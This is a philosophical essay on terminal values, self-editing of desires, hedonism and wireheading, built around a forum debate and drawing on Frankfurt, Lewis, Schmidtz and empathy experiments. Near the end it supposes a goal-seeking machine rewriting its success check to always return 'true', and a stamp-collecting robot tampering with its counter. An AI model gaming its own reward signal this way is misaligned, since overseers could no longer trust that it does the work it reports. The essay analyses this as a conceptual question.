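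People can already do something like editing their own minds. Connie can't seriously consider ignoring a bleeding child today, but Zimmerman says she could start steeling herself against such appeals and eventually become able to ignore them, just as someone who can't speak Swahili could start taking lessons.

Frankfurt had an answer in an earlier essay, which J. David Velleman discusses in *Self to Self*. A person with a true volitional necessity, Frankfurt's name for this kind of inability, finds it unthinkable both to perform the act and to form an effective intention to become willing to perform it. So the mother would refuse the first switch too. Velleman notes that this threatens a regress, because the inability to change must itself be one the person endorses and can't help endorsing, and so on without end. But if the mother knows that the first switch leads to the second, she can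 refuse both because either would lead her to stop loving her son, so she doesn't need a separate inability for each.

A mother who can't give up her love for her child might still lose it without setting out to. In the notes to *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, John Davenport separates weaker necessities, which a person can at least try to oppose, from stronger ones. His example of the weaker kind is Frankfurt's case of a mother who tries to give up her child for the child's good and finds that she can't. Someone bound by the stronger kind can't do anything in order to undermine her care, or experiment on herself in a way she knows would put it at risk. But she can still do something for another purpose and expect it to wear the care away as a side effect. A mother bound in this way might take a job at sea because the family needs money, expecting that years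 of absence will cool her feelings. Somebody else might also press a switch that removes her love while she sleeps.

Both routes show that her love can change, but Frankfurt never claimed it couldn't. He thought a few concerns, such as avoiding death and misery, are fixed in human nature, but that personal loves come and go. Neither route shows that she didn't love her son for his own sake beforehand. And if having a physical basis counted against her love, it would also count against everything else she wants, including any wish to edit herself, and against Pinyaka's willingness to rewire his brain.

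The objection does more damage to Frankfurt's claim that these necessities have authority over us. After a press, the woman might be wholeheartedly indifferent to the boy, with no wish to change. Davenport notes that Frankfurt thought higher-order volitions (roughly, wants about which of your desires should move you) keep their authority even if somebody implants them directly, a view Davenport finds highly counterintuitive. On that view, Frankfurt could explain why the loving mother refuses, but he couldn't say that the indifferent one has gone wrong. Altshuler raises a similar worry about Williams, using the example of a man who can't refuse his beloved anything, even if he has to embezzle from an orphanage. A year later the man finds her demanding, cares about the orphans and struggles to overcome his old compliance. Anyone who knows he might change like this has a reason to doubt that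 what he can't help caring about now should rule him. This doubt is about whether his values deserve to guide him, and he can have it even about things he wants entirely for their own sake.

### Wishing one could

Some people who find an act unthinkable are not glad that they do. Bennett Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* describes a spurned parent who really does care about his child but wishes he didn't care so much. If he could edit his own mind, such a parent might choose to care less.

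On Frankfurt's account, the father's love for his son isn't wholehearted. On Williams's, according to Altshuler, a person who sees an incapacity as a burden and works to overcome it has already stopped identifying with it, so the incapacity has become merely psychological. Helm replies that the father still cares about his son, even if he would rather not. In Helm's view, caring about something means having a pattern of emotions and desires that all concern it. The father is afraid when he hears that his son is ill, hopeful when the tests come back, and would be angry with anyone who cheated his son. If these feelings fit together, and would continue to do so in other circumstances, he cares about his son.

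Helm has the stronger argument, at least about what the father wants. The spurned father might want a switch that stopped him caring, but calling his love a burden describes his attitude to it and doesn't make his son's health a means to something else. A person can also lack a value he wants to have. Helm's executive Martin, who is absorbed in his career, sees that his family is slipping away from him and is troubled to find that he feels no great loss. He resolves to come to care about his children's interests, and would welcome a switch that made him care.

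### Caring without necessity

Davenport thinks Frankfurt didn't need to appeal to necessity. Frankfurt had argued that if people found no limits in themselves on what they could care about, their choices would be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be their own. Davenport replies that this overlooks people's ability to recognise that something is worth caring about before they have any desire connected with it, and to let that recognition guide them in taking it up as an end. This process, which he calls projective motivation, takes time and effort. Someone with no interest in rivers might learn what is happening to the one near her house, see that it is worth protecting, and gradually make its protection one of her aims. Her choice to care wouldn't be arbitrary, even though she could still give up that aim.

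Frankfurt would deny that there was anything for her to recognise, since he held that nothing is important except in relation to what somebody cares about. The dispute therefore depends on whether there are reasons to care that don't come from caring. But people do sometimes come to care deeply about things they could still give up, and this seems to be common. That casts doubt on Frankfurt's account even if Davenport's account of values is wrong.

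If Davenport is right, the mother might be fully able to press the switch and have no feeling of "I can't", yet keep her love because she thinks her son is worth it. An observer who inferred from the absence of necessity that she didn't love him would be wrong.

### An agent that can change everything

The mother has one switch, but imagine an agent with a switch for every desire, aversion and habit of thought it has, including any that would make it reluctant to use the others. It might seem that nothing could be unthinkable for this agent, because it could lose any of these at will and, as Williams said in a remark Altshuler quotes, "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity".

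An agent with full access to its own mind could switch off its love for someone only if it willed to, and having that ability doesn't make it will to. It has to decide with the values it has at that moment. If it loves someone wholeheartedly, it will find no reason to switch off that love or to make any edit that would lead it to do so. Formal models of agents that rewrite their own goals often have a similar result, under certain assumptions. So full access and volitional necessity are compatible. The necessity would be less secure than a human being's, because the agent would have many more opportunities to lose its love by accident, through a series of small edits made for other purposes.

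Zimmerman argues that nobody can intentionally do what he believes he can't avoid doing, just as a prisoner who knows there is no way out can't decide to stay in his cell. If so, an agent that could inspect its own mind completely might see that it was bound to refuse to give up a value, and then its refusal wouldn't be a decision. Luther's case is some evidence against this, if he meant his words literally, since he seems to have refused on purpose while believing he had no alternative.

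Frankfurt, as quoted by Velleman, thought that an agent with no such limits would have "no essential nature or identity". He held that a person who gives up a concern that defines him stops being the same person, as Agamemnon did when he had to choose between his daughter and his army. Velleman denies that people have motivational essences of this kind, though he agrees that they sometimes seem to. The mother is more likely to refuse the switch for her son's sake than to remain the same person, so it matters little to her case who is right. If she kept her love only to remain the same person, she would be keeping it as a means to her own survival.

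A mother who could press a switch to change the part of herself that loves her son, but refuses to, still cares about him for his own sake. She is a counterexample to what Pinyaka told Gram_Stone, that an agent probably couldn't care about anything for its own sake unless it had a part it couldn't modify. Frankfurt would have agreed with Pinyaka that an agent needs something it can't will away.

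## Whether wanting to keep a value is what makes it terminal

The mother who hands back the switch wants her son to flourish for his own sake, and she also wants to keep wanting it. The third premise of pinyaka's argument, the editing test, treats the second desire as necessary for the first, since it counts a value as terminal only if the agent would keep it when able to remove it. Nobody in the thread argued for this premise, but several philosophers have held similar views.

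### The case for the test

Most people would accept a cheap, safe treatment that permanently stopped their hiccups, and many would give up yawning too. Yawning involves something like a desire, since the urge comes first and is hard to resist, and people don't yawn as a means to anything else. Still, it would be odd to say that people value yawning, and one natural explanation is that nobody would miss the urge.

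Frankfurt (1971) gives a more serious example in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. His unwilling addict craves a drug and hates his addiction. He has tried everything he can think of to beat the craving, but he always gives in. He also wants to leave the drug alone, and this is the desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt thought such a man could meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. If the addict could edit his mind, he would remove the craving first.

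In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (2009; first published 1989) built a theory of value on this kind of case. He defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. The addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it.

In the same symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith gives a lighter example. He dislikes it when people grin constantly, but he doesn't care at all whether he goes on disliking it. He would readily consider getting rid of the dislike if someone gave him "a method and a motive", the same two conditions Pinyaka named. If Pinyaka's aversion to killing is like Smith's dislike of grinning, that would explain why Pinyaka wouldn't call the aversion a terminal value.

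These examples do show that, in ordinary English, a person's values are things the person endorses, which excludes a yawn. Lewis's proposal captures this by separating what people value from what they merely desire. But both groups contain ends as well as means, so his distinction isn't the one between ends and means. If pinyaka would happily lose his aversion to killing, it may not be one of his values in Lewis's sense, but it doesn't follow that he has the aversion as a means to anything.

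### Three addicts with one craving

Frankfurt described two more addicts, with the same physical addiction and an equally irresistible craving. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to restore it. The other is a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The wanton may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, and he may plan cleverly to get it, but he never considers which desire he would rather act on.

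Suppose the unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton each get a device that can delete the craving. The unwilling addict would use it and the willing addict wouldn't. The wanton has no view about whether to keep the craving, so it's hard to say what he would do. If the editing test defines what makes a value terminal, the craving is terminal in the willing addict, not terminal in the unwilling one, and possibly neither terminal nor non-terminal in the wanton.

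The unwilling addict wants nothing more from the drug than the willing addict does. (If both want it only for the high, the same argument applies to their desire for the high.) They differ in what they think of the craving. Frankfurt accepted that the unwilling addict acts on a desire that is literally his own, whether he takes the drug or resists it. The unwilling addict would remove his craving if he could, so it fails the editing test, but the test gives the wrong answer because the craving isn't a means to something else.

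Wantons are also a problem for the test. Frankfurt counted all very young children as wantons, along with every non-human animal that has desires. A baby who wants its mother to hold it has no further goal, and no opinion on whether to keep wanting this. On the simplest theory of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desiring tea just means being disposed to get some, which doesn't require any attitude about whether to still want tea next year. A definition that requires an attitude to one's own wants leaves out babies and dogs, which are some of the clearest cases of wanting a thing for itself.

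*Wanting to Want*, a LessWrong post, compares the heroin addict with Larry, a gay man whose upbringing taught him that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his neighbour Ted and desperately wants not to be. If Larry had a device like the addict's, he would use it, but nobody would conclude that he had wanted Ted only as a means to something else. If he gave up the beliefs he grew up with before getting the device, he would never use it. His attraction would then pass the test it had failed before, although what he wants from Ted may not have changed.

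If the test sorts these cases so badly, why does the unwilling addict seem to support it? Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, offers an explanation from experimental philosophy, which studies how people in general respond to philosophers' examples. Many people feel that an addict's craving isn't part of her "true self". Philosophers usually say this is because she rejects the craving, but Knobe argues that people feel this way because heroin is bad for her. He reverses the case by imagining a woman called Sandra who has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see her aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it.

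In a third case, neither desire is obviously good or bad. Sandra, a student, keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but on reflection she thinks she should study another. According to Knobe, most people say that her unreflective desire to read about the first subject comes from her true self.

These judgments are about the true self rather than terminal values, so they can't refute the test directly, but they weaken the example that seems to support it best. The reversed Sandra is also fairly similar to pinyaka, who thought he might rid himself of an aversion to killing if he had a reason. Sandra's reason is that she wants company. Her willingness to trade the aversion for company doesn't show that she had been avoiding heroin for the sake of something else.

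### Wanting a desire as a means

The test also wrongly passes some things that are only means. A man with diabetes might train himself to check his blood sugar several times a day, until skipping a check makes him uneasy. If someone offered to delete the habit, he would refuse, because he could fall dangerously ill without it. The habit therefore passes the test, even though he checks his blood sugar only to stay well. If a doctor cured him, he would gladly give the habit up.

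A supporter of the test could object that the man wants to keep the habit for the wrong kind of reason. In "Desired Desires", the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that a second-order desire may be instrumental. Frankfurt's 1971 paper contains an example, though he used it for another purpose. A doctor who treats addicts believes he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave their drug, so he wants to crave it too. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he can't.

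Suppose the doctor gets his wish. He now craves the drug for its own sake, and he keeps the craving as a means to better medicine. On his last day at work he would refuse to have it deleted, but the day after he retires he would ask for it to be deleted. The test would count the craving as terminal only on the first day, even though it would feel the same to him and be for the same thing on both.

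The unwilling addict's wish to lose his craving may also be instrumental. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, suggests that he presumably has this wish because he wants to be healthy and losing the craving would help. But the post also raises a puzzle about this explanation, because the addict's desire for heroin is stronger than his desire for health. By the same reasoning, he should have an even stronger wish to lose his desire for health, since it gets in the way of the heroin.

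Suppose a heroin addict values heroin at 10 and health at 6, and can't have both. Keeping his craving would get him heroin and deleting it would get him health, so by his own weights he should keep it, yet he longs to be rid of it.

One possible answer is that the weights depend on when you ask. At midnight, with the drug in front of him, heroin may count for 10. On a quiet morning, when he is planning the rest of his life, it may count for only 2, while health still counts for 6. He would then use the device in the morning and refuse it at midnight. So the editing test could give opposite results on the same day, even though he wants the drug for its own sake both times.

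Even in the morning, the deletion shows only that other motives outweigh the desire for heroin, 6 to 2. The addict may still value heroin for its own sake, just as the brother in Yudkowsky's example valued his sister's life even when the Earth outweighed it. The strength of the motive someone needs before giving up a value shows how much weight the value has. Weight doesn't determine whether something is an end or a means, since Smith's dislike of grinning is an end with very little weight and a diabetic's insulin is a means with a great deal.

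Perhaps the supporter could repair the test by removing all the other motives. Suppose the drug is free and harmless and upsets nobody, so the addict would gain nothing by losing the craving. He might well leave the craving alone, and it would then pass the test. If the diabetic is cured, he no longer has any reason to keep his habit, so it would fail. The repaired test sorts both cases correctly, but only because it has become the ordinary test for a terminal value, which is whether the want survives when nothing further depends on it. We can apply that test without mentioning the power to edit one's mind.

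The repaired test is also too strict for some kinds of love. A mother may want to keep loving her son largely because her love gets her up when he cries at night. If someone else would look after him equally well, she might not mind losing that love, though another mother might still treasure it for itself. The mother who wouldn't mind cares about her son but has no separate attachment to her own caring. By the repaired test her love isn't terminal, even though everything she does for him is for his sake. Like the mother who would press the switch to give her son the best possible life, she can endorse her love and still be willing to delete it.

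### Why someone has an end and how they pursue it

Harman's point is about people's reasons for wanting a desire. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) made a related point about their reasons for adopting an end. He was answering the view, which he quotes from Bertrand Russell, that we can use reason to choose the means to an end but not the end itself.

Schmidtz began with someone who wakes up wanting to run two miles. The runner might want to run for its own sake, which makes the run a final end, Schmidtz's term for a terminal value. Or the runner might want to be healthy, which makes the run an instrumental end. Or the runner might want some aerobic exercise. The run is itself that exercise, not a step toward it, so he called it a constitutive end. A single run can be more than one of these at once.

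Schmidtz added a fourth kind, the maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The name comes from the Greek word for midwifery. Kate, for example, is a teenager who badly wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She wants a career, and with it a set of goals to work towards. She decides on medicine, trains as a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Her teenage goal was maieutic because she achieved it by coming to have new ends such as this one.

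Schmidtz replied that Kate need not be pursuing surgery as a means to having a career, because people can have one reason for choosing an end and another for pursuing it. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she chose surgery because she wanted to settle on a career. Choosing it satisfied that wish, so she no longer pursues it, yet she goes on operating.

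Schmidtz gave himself as another example. He loves writing, and he may have nurtured that love partly because people who love to write do better at universities that expect research. If writing could only be a means to his career, he would have no desire to write once he retired, and he asked whether anyone finds that plausible. He treated this as a question about human psychology and granted that some people go on working at their careers only for the money or to keep busy. He needed to show only that an end adopted for a purpose can come to be pursued for itself, which seems to happen all the time.

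The same distinction applies to giving up an end, though Schmidtz didn't discuss editing. Suppose that at sixty Kate's hands begin to shake and she has to stop operating. She misses it so much that she takes a pill to end her love of surgery. She takes the pill for her own comfort, but that doesn't mean she spent thirty years operating for her comfort. The editing test uses her reason for giving up the end to determine how she pursued it while she had it, which is a separate question.

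Most of Pinyaka's values are of a kind that Schmidtz treated separately. People find themselves with some ends, such as survival or being good at what they do. Schmidtz thought that people don't need a reason to have such ends, but do need one to reject them rationally. Pinyaka also wanted a reason before he altered his moral values, so his remark fits an unchosen final end at least as well as a mere means.

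Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, also looks for the difference between final and non‑final valuing in the attitude itself, in a feature related to desire and the will. However that feature is best explained, it is part of how someone values a thing now, while the editing test concerns whether they would later change their own mind to remove or keep the value.

### The values least likely to change

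If we dropped the editing test and defined terminal values as those an agent is least likely to change, we would count some means as terminal. A woman might want money all her life, at twenty for a motorcycle, at forty for a house, and at seventy for her grandchildren's education. She always wants money as a means, but this definition would make it her most terminal value, because money is useful for almost any end she might have and so her desire for it is very stable.

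Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith gave a more careful account of stability in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (2014). They called an attitude robust if it holds up under experience, new information and reflection, and fragile if it doesn't. They proposed that a person's robust desires and beliefs are the ones that are truly their own. They were arguing partly against Frankfurt, for whom a desire counts as your own if you have the right higher-order desire about it. They wrote that an alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to get drunk didn't move her, yet that desire may be so central to who she is that it would be disingenuous for her to disown it.

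This is a plausible view of the alcoholic, and it gives another reason not to treat endorsement as the mark of what a person really wants. But Sayre-McCord and Smith weren't defining terminal values, and their account wouldn't work as a definition. They stressed that an attitude can be robust for many different reasons. In one of their examples, no evidence will change a mother's belief that her son is a responsible supermarket employee, because she never based it on evidence. Desires can also be stable for many different reasons, and one possible reason is that the thing desired is always useful.

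The definition would also reverse pinyaka's argument. If the values least likely to change are terminal, then a value he can't edit is terminal because he is stuck with it, which both he and Lumifer denied. He could reply that the question is whether the value would be stable if he had the tools to change it, but that would return him to the editing test.

### What a better-informed self would want

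Another proposal relies on what an improved version of the person would want. Murphy (1999) quotes Peter Railton's account of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. This is more demanding than the editing test because it excludes the effects of a person's present confusions. If pinyaka would delete his aversion to killing only because he misunderstands what life would be like without it, his better-informed self would advise against deleting it.

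Railton was describing what is good for someone. If his account is used to define terminal value, it runs into Harman's problem again. A tennis player might care so much about winning that she tenses up and loses. With full information, she might want her actual self to care less about winning, because she would then win more. Yet her actual self wants to win for its own sake. Her fully informed self may also want this, and may recommend caring less for that reason.

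We also have to decide which improved self to consult. Lewis listed five questions that his definition raises, and one is what conditions are ideal for valuing. The answer might be easy for an agent whose goals are written down in one place. You could give it more information and better reasoning, leave its goals alone, and see what it then wanted. But you could also just read the goals, without imagining an improved agent. Human beings don't seem to keep their goals in a separate place, so learning and reflecting can change what they want as well as what they believe.

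Suppose a young priest has doubts. If he spends ten years in a monastery and then ten years studying philosophy, he will read the philosophers as a settled believer and stay in the Church. If he reverses the order, he will enter the monastery as an atheist and leave within a month. Suppose also that both later selves have read the same books, know the same facts and reason equally well. One wants the young priest to devote himself to God, and the other wants him to stop. Their wishes can't both reflect what he ultimately values, and more information wouldn't settle which one does.

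If two ways of reflecting would turn a person into two different later selves, he could choose between them using his present preferences about how to reflect. But he may be torn or mistaken about those preferences too, and the improved self was supposed to correct his mistakes. He could instead ask which way of reflecting an improved self would choose, but that is circular, because each later self would probably recommend the way that produced him.

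It is still worth asking what you would want if you knew more. Correcting a belief about means, like the brother's about penicillin, is easy to understand because the end stays fixed. Improvements that change the ends themselves are harder to interpret. The improved self's wants may be good advice, but it is no longer clear that they show what the present person wants for its own sake.

### Moral concern and the dislike of grinning

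Smith contrasted his dislike of grinning with caring about justice, and the contrast helps explain why pinyaka's readiness to edit out his morality bothered the others in the thread. Smith was answering Philippa Foot, who had compared moral people to the citizens of Leningrad during the German siege. The citizens defended their city because they loved it, and were not troubled that this love was contingent. Foot saw nothing wrong with thinking of moral people as volunteers who love liberty and justice in the same way.

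Smith thought loving a city differs from loving justice. The people of Leningrad could have explained why they loved their city and not Berlin by saying that they grew up there. Someone who fights for justice isn't content with that kind of answer, because he thinks justice deserves his devotion. If he came to believe that nothing justified his concern for justice, and that he cared only because of his upbringing, the concern would begin to look like a dislike of grinning. He might then wonder whether he had a motive for undoing it, and Smith thought he would be right to panic at this.

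Smith also considered whether a further attitude could calm the panic. Perhaps someone can't seriously consider giving up his concern for justice because he dislikes the thought of a self without it. Smith found this unsatisfying because the dislike would be as arbitrary as the concern it was meant to protect, and a self who cared only about himself could dislike the just one in return. If that is right, the desire to keep a desire, which the editing test relies on, doesn't make the original desire any less arbitrary.

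But the citizens of Leningrad also show that an end can be terminal without a justification. According to Smith, they could give no distinctively rational defence of loving Leningrad over Berlin, yet they still fought for it. If pinyaka became convinced that his aversion to killing was an accident of evolution, he might lose his reason for protecting it. But the aversion could remain with no further reason behind it, much like Smith's dislike of grinning.

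The table compares four cases by whether the person wants the thing for its own sake, can alter the value, and endorses the value. "Alterable" means alterable with the tools people have now.

| Case | Wanted for its own sake | Alterable | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unwilling addict's craving | Yes | Not so far, despite trying | No |
| The diabetic's habit of checking his blood sugar | No | Yes, with some effort | Yes |
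| A mother's love for her son | Yes | Not at will | Usually, though Helm's spurned parent wishes he cared less |
| Pinyaka's aversion to killing | Disputed | Not at will | Not firmly, by his own account |

The craving and the mother's love have the same entry in the first column but usually opposite entries in the last column, so pinyaka's lack of endorsement can't settle the disputed entry. His other reason for answering "no" there was that he refrains from horrible acts only to avoid feeling horrible. That would make the aversion a means whether or not he could edit it.

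## Whether good feeling or reward is the only terminal value

Pinyaka told Lumifer that he would probably commit horrible acts if he could avoid feeling horrible about them and found some value in them. If he really refrains only to avoid that feeling, the argument about editing adds nothing.

On this account, behaving well is like taking aspirin, which people don't take if the headache goes away or they find a faster remedy. A device that switched off guilt would be Pinyaka's faster remedy, but behaving well would have been a means even before anyone invented the device.

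He thought that everyone else also values only reward signals terminally, though most people don't realise it.

### An offer of enough stimulation

Lumifer's offer of enough neural stimulation in return for running the baby-mulching machine is a good test of this view, because the stimulation would give Pinyaka the one thing he said he cared about. Suppose building the machine would cause him 50 units of horror and the stimulation would give him 1,000 units of reward. If nothing else counts, he should build it.

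Pinyaka accepted much of this, and said that in the right circumstances he would certainly switch off the parts of his brain that made him squeamish. But he also conceded that he wouldn't build the machine in his present condition, which is hard to reconcile with the figures.

He might doubt that the stimulation would arrive, or the thought of the machine might sicken him so much that he couldn't go through with it, whatever he expected to feel afterwards. The second explanation is plausible, but if it is right, a feeling causes his refusal without being its goal. If he were simply pursuing the best feelings he could get, he would put up with the sickness for the sake of the reward, as people put up with the dentist.

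Pinyaka also distinguished reward from pleasure. When someone in the thread mentioned Buddhists who live fulfilling lives without seeking pleasure, he guessed that sensory deprivation and rhythmic breathing make the brain release "some reward juice". If reward can include that, it is hard to think of a life that would be evidence against his view.

Lumifer said that few people say they want to go straight to wireheading, the site's word for stimulating one's own reward system directly. Pinyaka replied that many of the site's readers were trying to change their habits, which meant changing what they found rewarding. Lumifer answered that adjusting the system is different from discarding it. DanArmak suspected that people turn wireheading down mainly because of how it would look to accept it, and expected very many to choose it once it was available and didn't kill or disable them.

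### The case for hedonism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes motivational hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain motivate us, from ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is worth having and only pain is worth avoiding. Pinyaka needs the motivational view, because a terminal value is something a person wants, whether or not it is worth wanting.

One argument for motivational hedonism is that it is simple, because it can explain any action by one kind of motive, the desire for pleasure. But the same argument would support many rival theories. With enough ingenuity, someone could also explain every action by a concern for survival, or for living with integrity.

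*Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain why people seem to value so much besides good feeling. Its author starts from the fact that people know directly whether they like what they are experiencing, and offers to bet $2,000 against $1 that anyone being waterboarded would want to stop within three minutes. But people are bad at predicting what will make them feel good, so aiming directly at good feeling often fails. The author thinks values began as rules of thumb that reliably lead to better experience in the long run, and that people came to value these rules for their own sake. Honesty could be one such rule, since someone who keeps promises without calculating the benefit each time may end up with better friends than someone who calculates.

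According to the post, if you terminally value something other than anybody's good experience, then probably either it is a means to good experience or a process without feelings has at some point had "write access" to your values. The second possibility allows for terminal values other than good experience. Evolution has no feelings and has had write access to everyone's values, so it could have given people a concern for their children that doesn't depend on how the children make them feel. The author may still be right to doubt that people should have a value with that history, but this doubt doesn't show that the value isn't terminal.

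The first possibility is closer to Pinyaka's view, but the rules of thumb may have become ends since people adopted them, just as Schmidtz's Kate came to pursue surgery for its own sake. The post's view also counts anybody's good experience, so it could justify a woman making herself miserable to spare strangers pain. On Pinyaka's account, she would do this only if she got some reward from it.

### The mother and her son

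Yudkowsky used the example of the mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck to answer a philosopher who held much the same view as Pinyaka. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he explained that if she cared only about her own states of mind, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same.

Suppose a mother has to choose between two futures. In one, her son lives happily abroad, but she wrongly believes he is dead. In the other, he is dead, but forged letters convince her that he is happy. If she cares only about her own state of mind, she should choose the second. Many mothers would choose the first, even though it would leave them grieving.

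Yudkowsky accepted that a state of the mother's mind causes her to act, since she has to imagine her son alive in order to save him. But she imagines and prefers a future in which he is alive. She would be aiming at her own state of mind only if she imagined and preferred a future in which she believes he is alive.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and David Hume made the related point that people desire particular things, such as food, knowledge, fame, revenge and other people's happiness. Getting these things often feels good, but the good feeling usually depends on having wanted them. A football supporter is delighted when her team scores, while a visitor who doesn't care about football feels nothing.

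This doesn't quite refute the hedonist. A gambler is delighted to win a pile of chips, though he wants them only for the money. Similarly, the mother's relief at her son's escape shows that she wanted him to live, but not that she wanted it for its own sake.

Hedonists can use this gap by distinguishing basic desires from non-basic ones. A desire is basic if you have it independently of any thought about what else it might bring. They can then say that the mother's desire for her son's life is non-basic, because it depends on the thought that his living will please her or his death will hurt her.

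If someone dies saving another person, the hedonist needs to find some benefit to the rescuer. Batson and Shaw (1991) list several explanations that people might suggest for heroes who give up their lives. The heroes might be escaping the guilt they would otherwise feel, hoping for admiration or a reward in the next life, or misjudging the danger. In the encyclopedia's example of a soldier who dies for her comrades, the suggested benefit may be as small as half a second of pleasure at her own heroism.

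Some of these stories are surely true of some people, but being able to tell one is no evidence that it is true. Telling such stories can also make hedonism impossible to test. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between wrestling training that will hurt your knees and staying at home to eat linguine. Whichever you choose, a hedonist can find a pleasure that explains it.

### Leaving without helping

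To test the view, its supporters have to predict what people will do when they can get rid of a bad feeling without doing the good deed. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran experiments on this situation to test the hypothesis that people who feel for someone in distress help only because the distress upsets them. In-Mind's *Altruism* finds the same idea in Bernard Mandeville's explanation of why people save an innocent baby.

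The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of the experiments, from 1981. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she did a task. Elaine was working with the experimenters, who had recorded the scene in advance. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place.

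The researchers told some students that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and told the others that they could leave. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. They intended the similar answers to make students feel more for her.

Students who want only to end their own discomfort should help less when they can easily leave. Those who felt little for Elaine did, but those who felt more for her were willing to take the shocks even when leaving was easy. Further experiments had the same result, except that even many sympathetic students left when the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful. These students may still have cared about Elaine for her own sake, since a terminal value can lose to a strong wish to avoid pain.

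A hedonist could object that walking out of the room doesn't stop you thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. People who felt empathy tended to help even when they expected that to be easy. This experiment is the nearest thing to offering Pinyaka the machine with a guarantee that he will forget building it.

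According to the encyclopedia, these experiments don't settle the matter. Some participants may have feared punishment from God, which a promise of secrecy can't rule out. Others may have been following a social norm about helping. But if they wanted to follow the norm for its own sake, that would also refute hedonism, because following a norm isn't a feeling. The results make it less likely that everyone is as Pinyaka described, though he might still be right about himself.

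### A machine's success signal

Pinyaka also applied his view to machines, arguing that any machine that pursues a goal must have some part that checks whether it has succeeded. If a machine's job is to shoot blue objects with a laser, some part of it has to return "true" when the laser is hitting something blue. He thought the machine's real terminal goal was this "true". If a clever machine could rewrite itself, making the check always return "true" would be easier than hunting for blue objects.

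The unnamed commenter defined a terminal goal as one that refers to no further goal. Under that definition, shooting blue objects can be terminal even though the machine has to check its aim. A user called FeepingCreature agreed that some machines pursue reward, but said that reward is then their only terminal goal. Gram_Stone added that Pinyaka was treating reward maximisers, a special case, as the general case.

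Soares (2015), in *The Stamp Collector*, explains the difference with a robot that collects stamps. The robot uses its sensors to build a model of the world, predicts what each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the most predicted stamps. Some people insist that it must really be maximising a stamp counter inside itself. Suppose it has two options, with invented figures:

| Action | Predicted stamps | Predicted counter reading |
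|---|---|---|
| Buy stamps | 100 | 100 |
| Tamper with the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A robot that ranks actions by the number of stamps it predicts will buy stamps, while one that ranks them by the predicted counter reading will tamper with the counter. Both have to score the actions and compare the scores, but neither has to want a high score. Soares objects that saying the robot "really" chooses the highest counter reading explains one kind of choosing by another. We would still need to know how it chooses a counter reading, and if it can do that by predicting and comparing, it can choose stamps the same way.

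So Pinyaka's claim holds for the second kind of robot but not for all robots. The first robot has no reason to tamper, because it predicts that tampering won't produce any stamps. Under certain assumptions, one can also prove that such an agent won't rewrite its goal. Pinyaka came to accept that machines could work this way after reading parts of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which explain why a machine with properly ordered goals would reject wireheading as a strategy that fails.

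The same reasoning applies to his aversion to killing. Something in his brain must register the thought of killing as bad, or he would have no aversion. But he may still want not to kill anyone, rather than just want to prevent that reaction in his brain.

He could answer that his brain, unlike the stamp robot, learned what to want through reward. But how a want began doesn't determine what it is for, as with the prisoner who learned chess to pass the time. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, think that learning from reward can produce an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A child whose parents praise her for comforting her brother may come to want him to be happy, and keep wanting it when nobody is there to praise her.

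### Wanting and liking

Pinyaka's best evidence came from animals and people with electrodes in their brains. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that could press a lever to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres involved in reward. Rats will run uphill over hurdles or cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Given unlimited access, they may press it for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion. In one unpublished account, a monkey gripped the device so hard that the experimenter couldn't pry it loose.

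Researchers have tried this on people too. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath stimulated the brains of patients with schizophrenia at Tulane University. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, stimulating one area gave them pleasure but did little for their illness. In 1963 his group reported on a 35-year-old man who could use a lever and a button to activate electrodes in eight parts of his brain. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this experiment as a clear case of mind control.

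These results show that direct stimulation can overpower an animal's other motives, but not that the animal had pursued other things for the sake of stimulation. A rat that stops eating to press a lever may have wanted food for its own sake and now want the lever more. Heroin can also take over a parent's life, but it doesn't follow that the parent had loved the children for the sake of a feeling like the one heroin gives.

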